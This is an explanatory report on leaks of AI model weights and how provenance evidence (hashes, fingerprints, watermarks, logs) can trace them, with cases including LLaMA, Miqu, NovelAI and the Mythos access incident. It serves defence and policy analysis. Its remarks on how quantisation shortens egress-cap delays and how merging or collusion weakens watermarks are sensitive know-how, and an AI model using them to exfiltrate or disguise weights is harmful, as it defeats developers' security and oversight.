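# Tracing and preventing leaks of AI model weights

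## What a weight leak is and what provenance can show

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or trillions of weights, which together determine what the model produces for any input. They are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with the files, powerful enough computers and common software can run the model without its developer, and the developer cannot recall the files. A weight leak happens when a copy reaches someone who is not authorized to have it. Provenance is evidence of where a copy came from and who has had it.

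Some developers publish their models' weights, and others keep them closed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that a company running a closed model on its own machines can watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible, while people who run an open model on their own hardware can remove its safeguards unseen. When a closed model's weights leak, whoever holds a copy can use it as they would an open model.

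RAND (2024), an American research organisation, argued that developers should guard a model's weights before their other secrets because everything expensive about a model ends up in the weights. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which is the layout of the calculation that uses the weights. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the files.

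### Checkpoints, servers and tokens

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and developers save a copy of the weights at intervals. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A finished model therefore has a series of earlier, cruder versions, each of which can be run.

The weights can also change after training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, for instance on legal documents, and shifts the weights, often only a little. Quantisation rounds every weight so that it takes fewer bits to store. A quantised model usually answers much as it did before, although almost every number in the file is slightly different. Both matter for tracing because a model found on someone else's computer may no longer match the leaked file bit for bit.

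To answer customers, a developer loads the weights onto inference servers, the machines that hold the model and compute its replies. RAND points out that commercial models have to be online at nearly all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate the weights.

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens). At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. After "the boat drifted down the", a model might give "river" 70 per cent and "canal" 10 per cent, so the same question can produce different answers without any tampering. If a trusted machine repeats the calculation with the same weights, prompt and random numbers, it should produce the same tokens or very nearly. Replay checks on servers depend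 on this.

### How large the files are

The size of a model's files follows from two numbers, the count of weights (also called parameters) and the bits that each one takes. With eight bits to a byte,

size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8.

A trillion parameters at 16 bits come to 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At 4 bits the same model takes 0.5 TB.

Real files are close to the size this rule predicts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits should fill 810 gigabytes (GB), and GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* put an early copy at almost 820 GB. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format. The rule predicts 1.4 terabytes (TB), and the software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported 1.56 TB. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking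 has a trillion parameters at 4 bits, which should fill 500 GB, and Willison gives 594 GB. Most of such a gap usually comes from scaling factors, which 4-bit formats store alongside the weights, and from parts of the model that developers keep at higher precision.

Outsiders can shrink an open model further. *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026), a page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, offers a version of K3 cut to an average of 2.67 bits per weight. This reduced the files from 1,453.8 to 864.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7 per cent more than a gigabyte). Converting K3 to 4 bits would save nothing, as a Hugging Face user explained, because Moonshot already releases it at 4 bits.

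Size matters because large files take time to move. Copying 2 TB over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If an egress limit, a cap on outgoing data, cuts the connection to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes over 18 days. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, list such caps among the protections for weights because they let routine backups through but slow an unauthorised copy enough for somebody to notice it. They add that the cap works only if it covers every outgoing connection from every place where the weights are stored. RAND likewise assumes that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to spot. Size does help, but quantisation shortens the delay. At 4 bits, the 18 days shrink to under five, and the cap does not apply to a portable drive that someone carries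 out of the building.

### What counts as a leak

News reports use "leak" for several events in which nobody obtained the weights. In late 2024, a group of artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened it to the public through a page on Hugging Face. Notebookcheck called this leaking the model, but the model had never left OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could end the incident in roughly three hours by revoking access. The unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026 was also use of a hosted model. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes a criminal trade in such access, known as LLMjacking. Thieves steal the credentials for a hosted model and resell its computing time, and the victim receives the bill, in some cases over $100,000 for a single day. Replacing the credentials stops this kind of theft, but it does not disable a copy of the weights on someone else's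 disk.

A leak of source code is different from a leak of weights. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released around 500,000 lines of code, in about 1,900 files, from its programming tool Claude Code. Fortune (2026) noted that the weights of the Claude model were not exposed, so outsiders could study how the tool works but could not run the model themselves. Assuming roughly 40 characters per line, the code would total about 20 MB, one hundred-thousandth the size of a 2 TB model.

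Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is the hardest case to distinguish from a weight leak because it also gives someone a working model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is correct, the laboratories gained some of Claude's abilities without obtaining its weights. A distilled model has its own weights and often a different size and architecture, so it would not contain a mark hidden in Claude's weights, although turns of phrase might carry over. RAND uses a broader definition that covers "theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights". That may be better for judging harm, but a narrower definition that excludes distillation is more useful for provenance, because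 methods that recognise a copied file have little to detect when no file was copied.

Taking an incomplete model may or may not count as a weight leak. Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other firms, found that a breach in early October 2026 had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete" could describe a checkpoint, which is a model partway through training. If an intruder copied one, that is a leak, though the model may not be very good. It could also describe a file with some layers missing, which does not run, and taking one is better called an incomplete exfiltration. 杨 writes of unfinished weights, which suggests checkpoints but does not confirm it.

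A recipient can break a model's licence without leaking the model. If a university receives a closed model for noncommercial research and sells a service built on it, the university has broken its licence, but there has been no leak because nobody new holds a copy. If one of its researchers sends the files to a friend, that is a leak, even if the friend never opens them. The best-known leak began with licensed recipients. Meta gave LLaMA to researchers under a noncommercial licence in February 2023, and *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that it was on the forum 4chan a week later. In 2024, RAND counted that case and "arguably" one more, a model from the French company Mistral that circulated as Miqu.

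Under this definition, an early copy of an open model can still count as a leak after the model's official release. The 820 GB copy of Llama 3.1 405B also appeared on 4chan, just ahead of the official release, and GenAI360 traced it to a Hugging Face repository where the files had been exposed by accident. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* dates the release to 23 July 2024. Before that date nobody outside Meta had permission to hold the weights, so the early copy was a leak. Strictly, it remained one after the release, because Meta's download page on Hugging Face requires people to accept a licence and give contact details, and the early downloaders had done neither. But by then the leak did almost no harm. RAND leaves published models out of its analysis because it sees no value in securing particular copies of them. Tracing the early copy could still have helped Meta find the security hole before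 a model it did not mean to publish leaked the same way.

Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it within hours because they had missed a required toxicity test. Several people had already downloaded it and put it back online, and 404 Media judged that it could never be removed from the internet. The release was as irreversible as a leak, but it was not one, because the developer had published the model itself.

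### Four questions, and the evidence for each

A developer that fears a leak may want to know whether weights are leaving now, whether a model found elsewhere is its own, which copy that model came from, and who leaked that copy. These questions require quite different evidence, though people tend to confuse them. A hypothetical case shows what each kind of evidence can establish. A developer gives identical copies of a closed model to 40 institutions, and 25 people at each can open the files. Some months later, a model of about the same size appears on a file-sharing site.

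A developer can detect weights leaving only by watching network traffic while the copying is happening. An alarm on the developer's network would show that a lot of data had gone out, but not that the data were weights or where they ended up. The absence of an alarm proves even less in this example, because the model is also on forty other networks that the developer doesn't monitor.

The developer has several tools for deciding whether the found model is its own. A file hash is a short string computed from every bit of a file. Two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical, but changing a single bit changes the hash completely, so a quantised or fine-tuned copy will not match. A query fingerprint, which is a secret question and answer trained into the model, survives some of these changes, and anyone who can query the found model can check for it. An intrinsic fingerprint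 is a trait the model has without anyone adding it, such as a statistical pattern in its weights.

A match on any of these would show the developer that the model is its own, but not which of the forty copies it came from, because all forty would match equally well. A match also doesn't prove wrongdoing by itself. The shrunken Kimi K3, for example, derives from Moonshot's files, and its uploader openly states this provenance, including the exact revision of the source.

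A developer can tell which copy leaked only if the copies differed before they went out. One way to make them differ is to give each a watermark, a secret bit pattern that the developer puts into the weights and reads back with a key. The watermark's message, called the payload, could be a recipient number. Six bits give 64 numbers, enough for forty institutions, and ten bits would serve a thousand. The difficulty is making the pattern withstand fine-tuning, quantisation, deliberate attempts to remove it, and collusion, in which several recipients compare their copies to find where they differ.

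Suppose the payload reads 17. The developer now knows which copy leaked, but 25 people at institution 17 could open that copy, and so could an intruder on the institution's network. The developer's own staff also had the copy before sending it out, so institution 17 can argue that the leak came from them. Identifying the person who leaked it takes other evidence: access logs, testimony, and a custody record showing who received each copy, when, and on whose authority.

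In their catalogue's entry on leaks of model weights, Gipiškis and colleagues write that the risk can rise as more people gain access, and that the source becomes harder to identify. The entry contains no measurements, but arithmetic supports the claim about risk. If each holder independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, ten holders would make a leak about 10 per cent likely and a hundred would make it 63 per cent likely. The claim about tracing holds for identical copies, where every new holder is one more suspect. It is weaker for marked copies, because doubling the number of recipients requires only one more bit of payload, though more recipients also have more opportunity to collude.

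According to the same entry, authorised people may pass weights on without permission. Nearly all the remedies in the catalogue's cybersecurity chapter are meant to stop the files from getting out: access controls, bandwidth caps, isolated test environments, and structured access, where outsiders use the model through a monitored service and never receive the weights. Structured access is probably the best of these when it is possible, but it doesn't work for a researcher who needs to study the weights themselves or a customer who must run the model on its own premises.

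### Deterring someone who already has a copy

Access controls can't stop a leak by a recipient who was authorised to have the weights, but a developer can still change what that recipient expects to happen afterwards. Roughly, leaking isn't worthwhile when the chance of being identified, multiplied by the penalty for being identified, exceeds whatever the leaker gains. If forty institutions hold identical copies and there is no other clue, each has a 2.5 per cent chance of being the source, and no court or employer will act on that. If the leaked copy contains the payload 17, suspicion narrows to the one institution that received that copy, and a lost contract, a lawsuit or the end of a career becomes a real prospect.

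A developer that can't tell holders apart can only punish all of them or none. According to the artists who gave the public access to Sora, OpenAI responded by shutting off early access for all of them. Whether or not OpenAI could have identified the people responsible, penalizing the whole group gives each member little reason to be careful, since careful members receive the same penalty.

This reasoning about incentives holds only if the recipient knows or suspects that the copies are marked, believes the marks will survive, and can be penalized. An anonymous protester who expects to be admired for the leak may accept the risk. An intelligence service or criminal group that breaks into institution 17 has no reason to care about the mark, because the number in the stolen copy identifies the institution. The institution does have a strong reason to care, because the mark could embarrass it,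 so marking might do more to improve its server security than to stop its staff from leaking.

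## Leaks by approved recipients: LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu in 2024

People with approved access to two restricted language models leaked the weights online. Meta's LLaMA reached 4chan in March 2023, and Mistral's Miqu followed in January 2024. RAND counted two irreversible leaks, LLaMA and, arguably, Miqu. Each copy came with a possible trace of its source. Somebody had left a download link among LLaMA's files, and Miqu had a watermark.

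### How Meta gave out LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a family of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. In a statement quoted in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the company said that few researchers had full access to large models, which held back work on problems such as bias and misinformation. Meta therefore wanted to share the weights themselves with some outsiders. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta offered them under a noncommercial research licence and decided "on a case-by-case basis" among applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories.

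According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository, applicants filled in a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed the applicant a signed URL, which is a web address that includes its own proof of permission. The applicant pasted the URL into a short script, which downloaded the files. The server checks only the URL, so anyone who has a working one can use it.

Once the download finished, no technical measure tied the files to the recipient. Meta depended on choosing trustworthy people and on those people following the licence. An egress limit would not have helped, because Meta's download server existed to send the weights out.

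### The torrent and the link inside it

The Verge dates the leak to 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday, which would be 2 March, and gives the poster's username as llamanon. The post, in a 4chan thread about chatbots, linked to a torrent. People who download a torrent also send pieces of the files to one another, so the files need no central server. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to save bandwidth.

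The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the official one and that they matched. The download was also about the right size, at 235 GB. The four models have 118 billion weights in total, which should take up 236 GB at 16 bits each. Meta would not discuss the leak's authenticity or origin with The Verge. Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

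Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, found the clue to the source. In an interview with The Verge, whose transcript he posted under the username shawwn, he said that he started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and began looking through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working download link. Presser believed that Meta had sent this link to the leaker, who had included it in the torrent by accident. According to the notes on his project page, the link was in the download script, where Meta had instructed recipients to paste their links. It downloaded LLaMA directly from Meta at up to 220 megabytes per second, roughly 20 times the speed of the torrent. Presser announced the discovery on Twitter, and Meta closed the link within about two hours.

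### What the link could prove

Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker from the link in the torrent. He had no inside knowledge of Meta's system, but he supposed that Meta generated a unique link for each approved applicant and kept a list of the links it sent. According to Meta's instructions, approved applicants received a signed URL by email, which supports part of his account, but the instructions don't specify that each URL was different. If Meta sent the same URL to a group of applicants, the link would have identified only the group.

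Analytics India Magazine described the trace differently, reporting that the leaker had left a "unique identifier code in the leaked model", which Meta had implemented "specifically to track down leakers". If that were right, each researcher's weights would have differed slightly from everyone else's. Di Ferrante's comparison is evidence against this, although The Verge doesn't explain how he made it. Better evidence comes from a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. About three weeks after the leak, Walter and Rusnak (2023), in *Revert "Delete SHA256SUMS for now"*, restored a list of file hashes to the program, and the program's instructions include checking the original Meta files against that list. A single list works for everyone only if everyone's files are identical. Even if the list was compiled from the leaked copy, any researcher with an individually marked official copy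 would have got a mismatch. The magazine most likely mistook the link in the script for a mark in the model.

Identical copies also make the link slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Presser found that the files he had downloaded exactly matched those in the torrent. If Meta gave everyone the same files, the weights in the torrent could have come through anyone's link. The script shows only that whoever packed the torrent, or someone who supplied them with files, had this particular link. Still, it would be odd for someone to download the weights through one link and include a different one in the torrent.

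If Meta did look up the link and found that it belonged to a doctoral student, it would know only whose access the leaker had used. The student might have posted the torrent or forwarded the email to a colleague who did. An intruder might have been reading the student's mail, or someone might have invented the student and got past the vetting. Meta's server logs, if it kept them, could have helped by showing when and from which network addresses people had used the link. They would have been most useful for the days before Presser's announcement, because strangers were using the same link after that.

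Presser also thought the leaker was not a Meta employee, because Meta had been sending links to selected outside researchers. That is a reasonable first guess, but an employee might have had a link too, or been able to make one.

It is unclear whether Meta ever acted on the link. Analytics India Magazine saw no sign of action in the first few days, and Meta's statements to Vice and The Verge mention none. Meta may have confronted the recipient privately, or it may have decided that pursuing an academic in public would lose it too much goodwill. Presser expected Meta to reason this way about people who merely used the link, since it had advertised LLaMA as open.

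### Takedown requests and a letter from the Senate

Vice reported that Meta sent takedown requests for the copies within days of the leak, and that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload LLaMA's weights. In *Legal issue(s)* on Hugging Face, the staff member osanseviero passed on one of Meta's requests to the owner of a page and asked both sides to discuss it in public.

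The fullest surviving example is Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which the firm OpSec Online sent to GitHub for Meta on 20 March, 17 days after the torrent. It concerns Presser's project, llama-dl, and claims that Meta owns the copyright in LLaMA, though whether copyright protects model weights at all was an open legal question. The notice also alleges that most of the project's forks (copies made by other GitHub users) infringed in the same way. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

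Presser had put a script on GitHub that downloaded the weights from storage elsewhere. Removing 403 copies of the script made LLaMA harder to find through GitHub, but it did not affect the torrent or the models people had already downloaded. In the notice, Meta also asked GitHub to take "appropriate actions" against the account holder, Presser, who had redistributed the files openly and under his own name. The notice did not mention the person who had leaked them.

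On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a subcommittee for privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak in a letter published by the US Senate (2023). They considered LLaMA's spread predictable given how few protections Meta had used. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and noted that Meta called the event a leak while its chief AI scientist was describing open models as key to its commercial success. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what technical and administrative safeguards it had used, and whether anyone had assessed the risk of the weights spreading beyond approved recipients. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through a monitored service or a restricted environment on its own machines, and they requested documents on takedown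 notices and on any attempt to track where LLaMA had gone.

The senators faulted Meta's decision to hand out the files and did not ask who had leaked the model. With hindsight, their focus seems the more useful one. If a company gives identical copies to many people, any of whom can publish the model, finding the leaker will not make the next release much safer.

Stella Biderman, who directed the research lab EleutherAI, feared the opposite effect, telling The Verge that leaks like this one would damage trust between companies and the academics they share research with, and make it harder for people to release things. That did not happen at Meta, at least not straight away. Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research practices. Meta did put tighter limits on later download links. It told users of Llama 3, a successor whose weights it made available under a licence,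 that links would expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. Such limits would probably have made the LLaMA link useless by the time Presser found it, but they would not have stopped the leaker, who needed the link only once.

### Miqu appears on Hugging Face and 4chan

On or about 28 January 2024, a Hugging Face user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b. VentureBeat reports that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, linked to it on 4chan the same day, and that people who tried the model found it surprisingly good. According to the same report, EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, placed it close to GPT-4, then the leading model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most early tests, and in some beat Mistral Medium, the company's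 strongest model at the time.

Outsiders soon suspected that the model came from Mistral. The uploader's description gave the same prompt format (the arrangement of markers that separates a user's words from the model's) as Mistral's. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Some people thought Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, since it was known for releasing models without announcement, sometimes with nothing but a torrent. Others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

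None of this was good evidence. Anyone can train a model to use Mistral's prompt format, and an uploader can choose any name, so both clues could have come from a hobbyist who had fine-tuned an open model and wanted attention. The high scores made that less likely, because few groups could have trained such a model, but they did not show whether the model had been officially released or stolen. The outsiders had guessed the developer correctly but could not tell who had released the model.

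### What Mistral's chief executive said

Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", which Mistral had distributed "quite openly". He said Mistral had been in a hurry to start working with a few selected customers, so it had retrained Meta's openly available Llama 2 as soon as it had its whole computing cluster. It had finished the main training, he said, on the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B. Slashdot reported the news on 31 January, three days after the upload.

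This is the developer's own account, and no independent evidence accompanied it. Mensch had a motive to counter the theory that Mistral had staged the leak. Still, it is hard to see why he would invent a careless customer, since that story does not reflect well on how Mistral protects its models.

Much of the interest in Miqu since then has come from Mensch's bracketed mention of a watermark. He did not explain what kind it was. It might have been a bit pattern in the weights, a query fingerprint, or a statistical pattern in the generated text. He also did not say whether each customer's copy had its own payload, without which the watermark could not have been used to identify the customer.

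He also did not say that Mistral used the watermark to find the source. Mistral could have recognised its own model by comparing the leaked weights with its originals, and it had so few early customers that it could have asked each of them. Unless Mistral had given separate copies to individual people, a recipient number would have identified only the company, so Mistral probably learned about the employee from the customer, from account records or from the employee.

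Mentioning the watermark was useful even if it played no part in the investigation, because every other early customer could now read that Mistral marked its copies and had found out within days who was responsible. Mensch did not say whether Miqu's leaker had known about the watermark beforehand, so the leak is poor evidence that watermarks fail to deter leaks.

### A request for attribution

Mistral's public response was much milder than Meta's. Mensch suggested a change to the description on the leaked model's page, saying the uploader "might consider attribution". Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder found any sign that Mistral wanted the model removed. The page was still up when VentureBeat published its article.

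Most users who replied in the Hugging Face thread *Might consider attribution* treated the exchange as a joke, and many praised Mistral for its good humour. Several asked the company to publish the original 16-bit weights, which nobody outside it had, arguing that there was nothing left to protect because others had already converted the leaked version back to 16 bits. One user pointed out that converting the files makes them larger but does not restore the precision lost in quantisation, so the original weights were still better than any leaked copy. Another user, angry at the whole thread, wrote that Miqu was a stolen model, that Mistral had been generous to leave it up, and that demanding more from the company was absurd.

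One user in the thread asked whether the leaker had got round the watermark by quantising the model. Someone replied that Mistral itself had shared a quantised version with its partners. Both were guessing, but the reply fits Mensch's description of the leaked version as both quantised and watermarked. If the reply is right, the watermark was present in the quantised files, and not only in a higher-precision original. That would not show whether Mistral could still read it in the copies that users later converted.

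Mensch never explained why Mistral didn't send takedown notices, but there are several possible reasons. The model was old by Mistral's standards and was built on another developer's model, so Mistral was giving up less than Meta had. Mistral's reputation also depended on people who liked open models, and they were now enjoying this one. Finally, Meta's experience the year before gave Mistral little reason to expect notices to work.

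### Why nobody could take the copies back

Presser's notes show how quickly a developer can lose control of leaked weights. In an archived version of his project page, shawwn (2023) records at 2:43 a.m. US central time that Meta has closed the link, and at 3:58 that he has put all the weights on other servers. Meta had reacted within hours, in the middle of a weekend night, but gained only about 75 minutes. Closing the link stopped new downloads from Meta's server, but the torrent had never depended on that server, and one person who already had the files was enough to make them available again.

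Even without the new servers, the torrent would have spread the model quickly. Presser measured a download speed of about 11 megabytes per second, at which the full set takes six hours. If everyone with a complete copy passed on one more every six hours, one copy would become 16 in a day and 4,096 in three days. Real torrents don't grow so regularly, and most people soon stop sharing, but GitHub didn't receive the notice about llama-dl until the eighteenth day.

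Users also modified the leaked copies. Within days, one user reported running the largest LLaMA model on a single rented processor for about $1.50 an hour, after quantising it to 8 bits. Analytics India Magazine found others running LLaMA on an ordinary graphics card, and the smallest version on the main processor of a home computer. A website that blocked LLaMA by its file hashes would have missed these versions. Users converted Miqu the other way, turning its quantised weights back into 16-bit files. If Mistral had persuaded Hugging Face to delete the original page, those conversions would have remained wherever people had saved them.

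The two traces differ most in how easily a leaker can leave them behind. LLaMA's link was in a small script beside the weights, and anybody who shared the weights without the script passed on no trace. The link survived because the leaker had overlooked it. Any outsider could read it, though only Meta could match it to a name. A watermark in the weights goes wherever they go, unless later changes damage it, but outsiders had to take Mensch's word for Miqu's because they couldn't read it without the key. Both traces depended on the developer's record of who had received each copy. Neither kind would have helped with the early copy of Llama 3.1 405B, which came from an exposed repository rather than a recipient.

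Structured access, which the senators had raised as an alternative, was reportedly circumvented in April 2026. Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that a small group had been using Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview since its release. One member worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the training company Mercor. Again, someone with partly legitimate access had gone beyond it, and the group could still use the model when the story came out. But there were no reports that the group had taken the weights, so Anthropic, which said it was investigating, could still cut off its access.

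## Break-ins and insider theft at AI companies, 2022 to 2026

LLaMA and Miqu leaked through people the developers had trusted with the files. In other incidents, intruders or employees took material from AI companies. Finished models were certainly taken in only one of the six incidents in the table, the break-in at NovelAI.

| Incident | What the intruder or insider got | How it came to light | Marks and logs |
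|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Complete image models | Copies circulated online | No known mark; a notebook's title gave away one distributor |
| OpenAI staff forum, early 2023 | Design details from staff discussions | OpenAI told staff in April 2023; the press found out in July 2024 | Unknown |
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Over 1,200 documents, many about chips and supercomputers | Google heard about the engineer's start-up and checked his network history | Logs showed the uploads, but only after the fact |
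| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model | A press report | Request logs could show which account the group used |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Logs showed what the intruder did, but not who it was |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete models | Fireworks noticed misuse of its credentials | Investigators found further losses about five weeks later |

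### NovelAI's image models and their descendants

The company Anlatan runs NovelAI, an online service for generating stories and pictures. According to a copy of NovelAI's Wikipedia article on iiab.live, the image generator launched on 3 October 2022. Anlatan built it from Stable Diffusion, an image model with published weights, and trained it on pictures from Danbooru, a site where volunteers label anime art in detail. Before the end of the month, an intruder stole the image models, and copies soon spread online.

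The theft was easier to exploit than the theft of a large language model would be. Hobbyists already had programs for running Stable Diffusion, so they did not need to work out the architecture. The files were also small, since Stable Diffusion's roughly one billion weights take up 2 GB at 16 bits each. A gigabit connection slowed to a hundredth of its speed would still copy 2 GB in less than half an hour, so an egress limit designed for terabytes would hardly have mattered.

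Anlatan was still trying to get copies removed on 12 November, when it sent Google a takedown notice alleging that a notebook on Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser, was distributing leaked NovelAI checkpoints. A Hugging Face user reproduced the notice in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a post whose title alleges copyright infringement. Anlatan's evidence was the notebook's title, which it said "conveys the intent of the owner". Such evidence is enough when distributors advertise what they have, but it doesn't help if someone renames the file.

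Hobbyists also mixed the stolen weights into other models. Two models that both started as Stable Diffusion usually have the same layout, so software can average them weight by weight. If A and B are matching weights in the two models,

merged weight = s × A + (1 − s) × B,

where s is the first model's share. An equal merge with NovelAI's model is half NovelAI. If someone merges the result equally with an unrelated model, the share falls to a quarter, and after another such merge it is an eighth. Each merge changes almost every number, so none of these descendants would match the stolen file's hash. Someone who downloads a merged model may not know that it contains stolen weights, and can pass them on in a further merge without meaning to.

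According to the Hugging Face post, Anything V3.0, an anime image model, is one of these descendants. The notice reproduced in the post does not prove this, because Anlatan was complaining about a notebook that distributed NovelAI's own files. The post's title also mentions comparison pictures from the "Hello Asuka" test, which hobbyists used to check whether a model on their own computer drew the same picture of an anime character as NovelAI's service, given the same prompt and the same random numbers. An identical picture is strong evidence of identical weights. A merged model would draw a somewhat different picture, and a partial resemblance is much weaker evidence of copying, since two models trained separately from Stable Diffusion on similar anime art might also draw similar pictures.

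A recipient number in the weights would not have identified the thief, because the files came from Anlatan itself. A watermark could have helped Anlatan prove that a merged model contained its work, if the pattern was still readable at half or a quarter of its original strength.

### OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report, attributes this account to two people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

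A company that learns how OpenAI trains its models may be able to train better ones, but unlike a company that steals the weights, it still has to pay for the training. Design details could also help someone run weights they steal later.

OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* reports that they decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not notify law enforcement either. The public found out in July 2024, and only because two people spoke to a newspaper. It is unclear how OpenAI noticed the hacker or whether its logs showed which discussions the hacker had read.

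### Linwei Ding and Google's documents

Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in May 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. Information Age, citing the US Justice Department, reports that he copied confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them in December 2023, two weeks before leaving Google. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, the government counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets. They covered how Google designs specialised chips and combines them into supercomputers for training large language models, the process that produces the models' weights.

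Prosecutors expanded the case against Ding over time. They first announced four counts of trade-secret theft, and the deputy attorney general cited over 500 confidential files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A later indictment had seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. By then, the alleged totals were over 1,200 documents and more than 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

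On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts he had been convicted of, because the evidence did not show that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial had linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government. The seven theft convictions stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

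Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Prospective thieves may conclude from this case that the punishment, even after a conviction, is lighter than the headlines about espionage suggested.

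Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads, but nobody acted on them for more than a year. According to the 2024 indictment, Google learned at the end of December 2023 that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his past network activity and found the uploads.

He copied too little data for the volume to give him away. At around 3,000 characters a page, 14,000 pages of plain text come to 42 MB, about one fifty-thousandth the size of a 2 TB model. Diagrams would add to that, but he also spread the copying over a year. An insider copying weights would be much easier to spot, but only if somebody monitored the traffic, and apparently nobody at Google did so closely enough.

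The case also shows the limits of even good provenance evidence in a prosecution. Google could establish who took the documents, which ones he took and when, but this did not show which government, if any, he meant to help.

### The Mythos "leak"

In April 2026 Fortune reported that members of a private Discord chat had used Anthropic's AI model Mythos without permission (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The article was headlined "A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos", but nobody reported that the group had copied the weights. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

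Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the access from the report, or at least had not finished investigating. A watermark in the weights could not have helped, because the group never had the files. If the servers logged requests, those logs could have helped by showing Anthropic or its vendor which account the group had used and how heavily.

The group had guessed where to find Mythos with the help of details stolen earlier from the training company Mercor. According to Fortune (2026), the hacking group Lapsus$ had published samples of allegedly stolen Mercor data that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to AI systems. A company that focuses only on protecting its weights could easily overlook this kind of data held by its suppliers.

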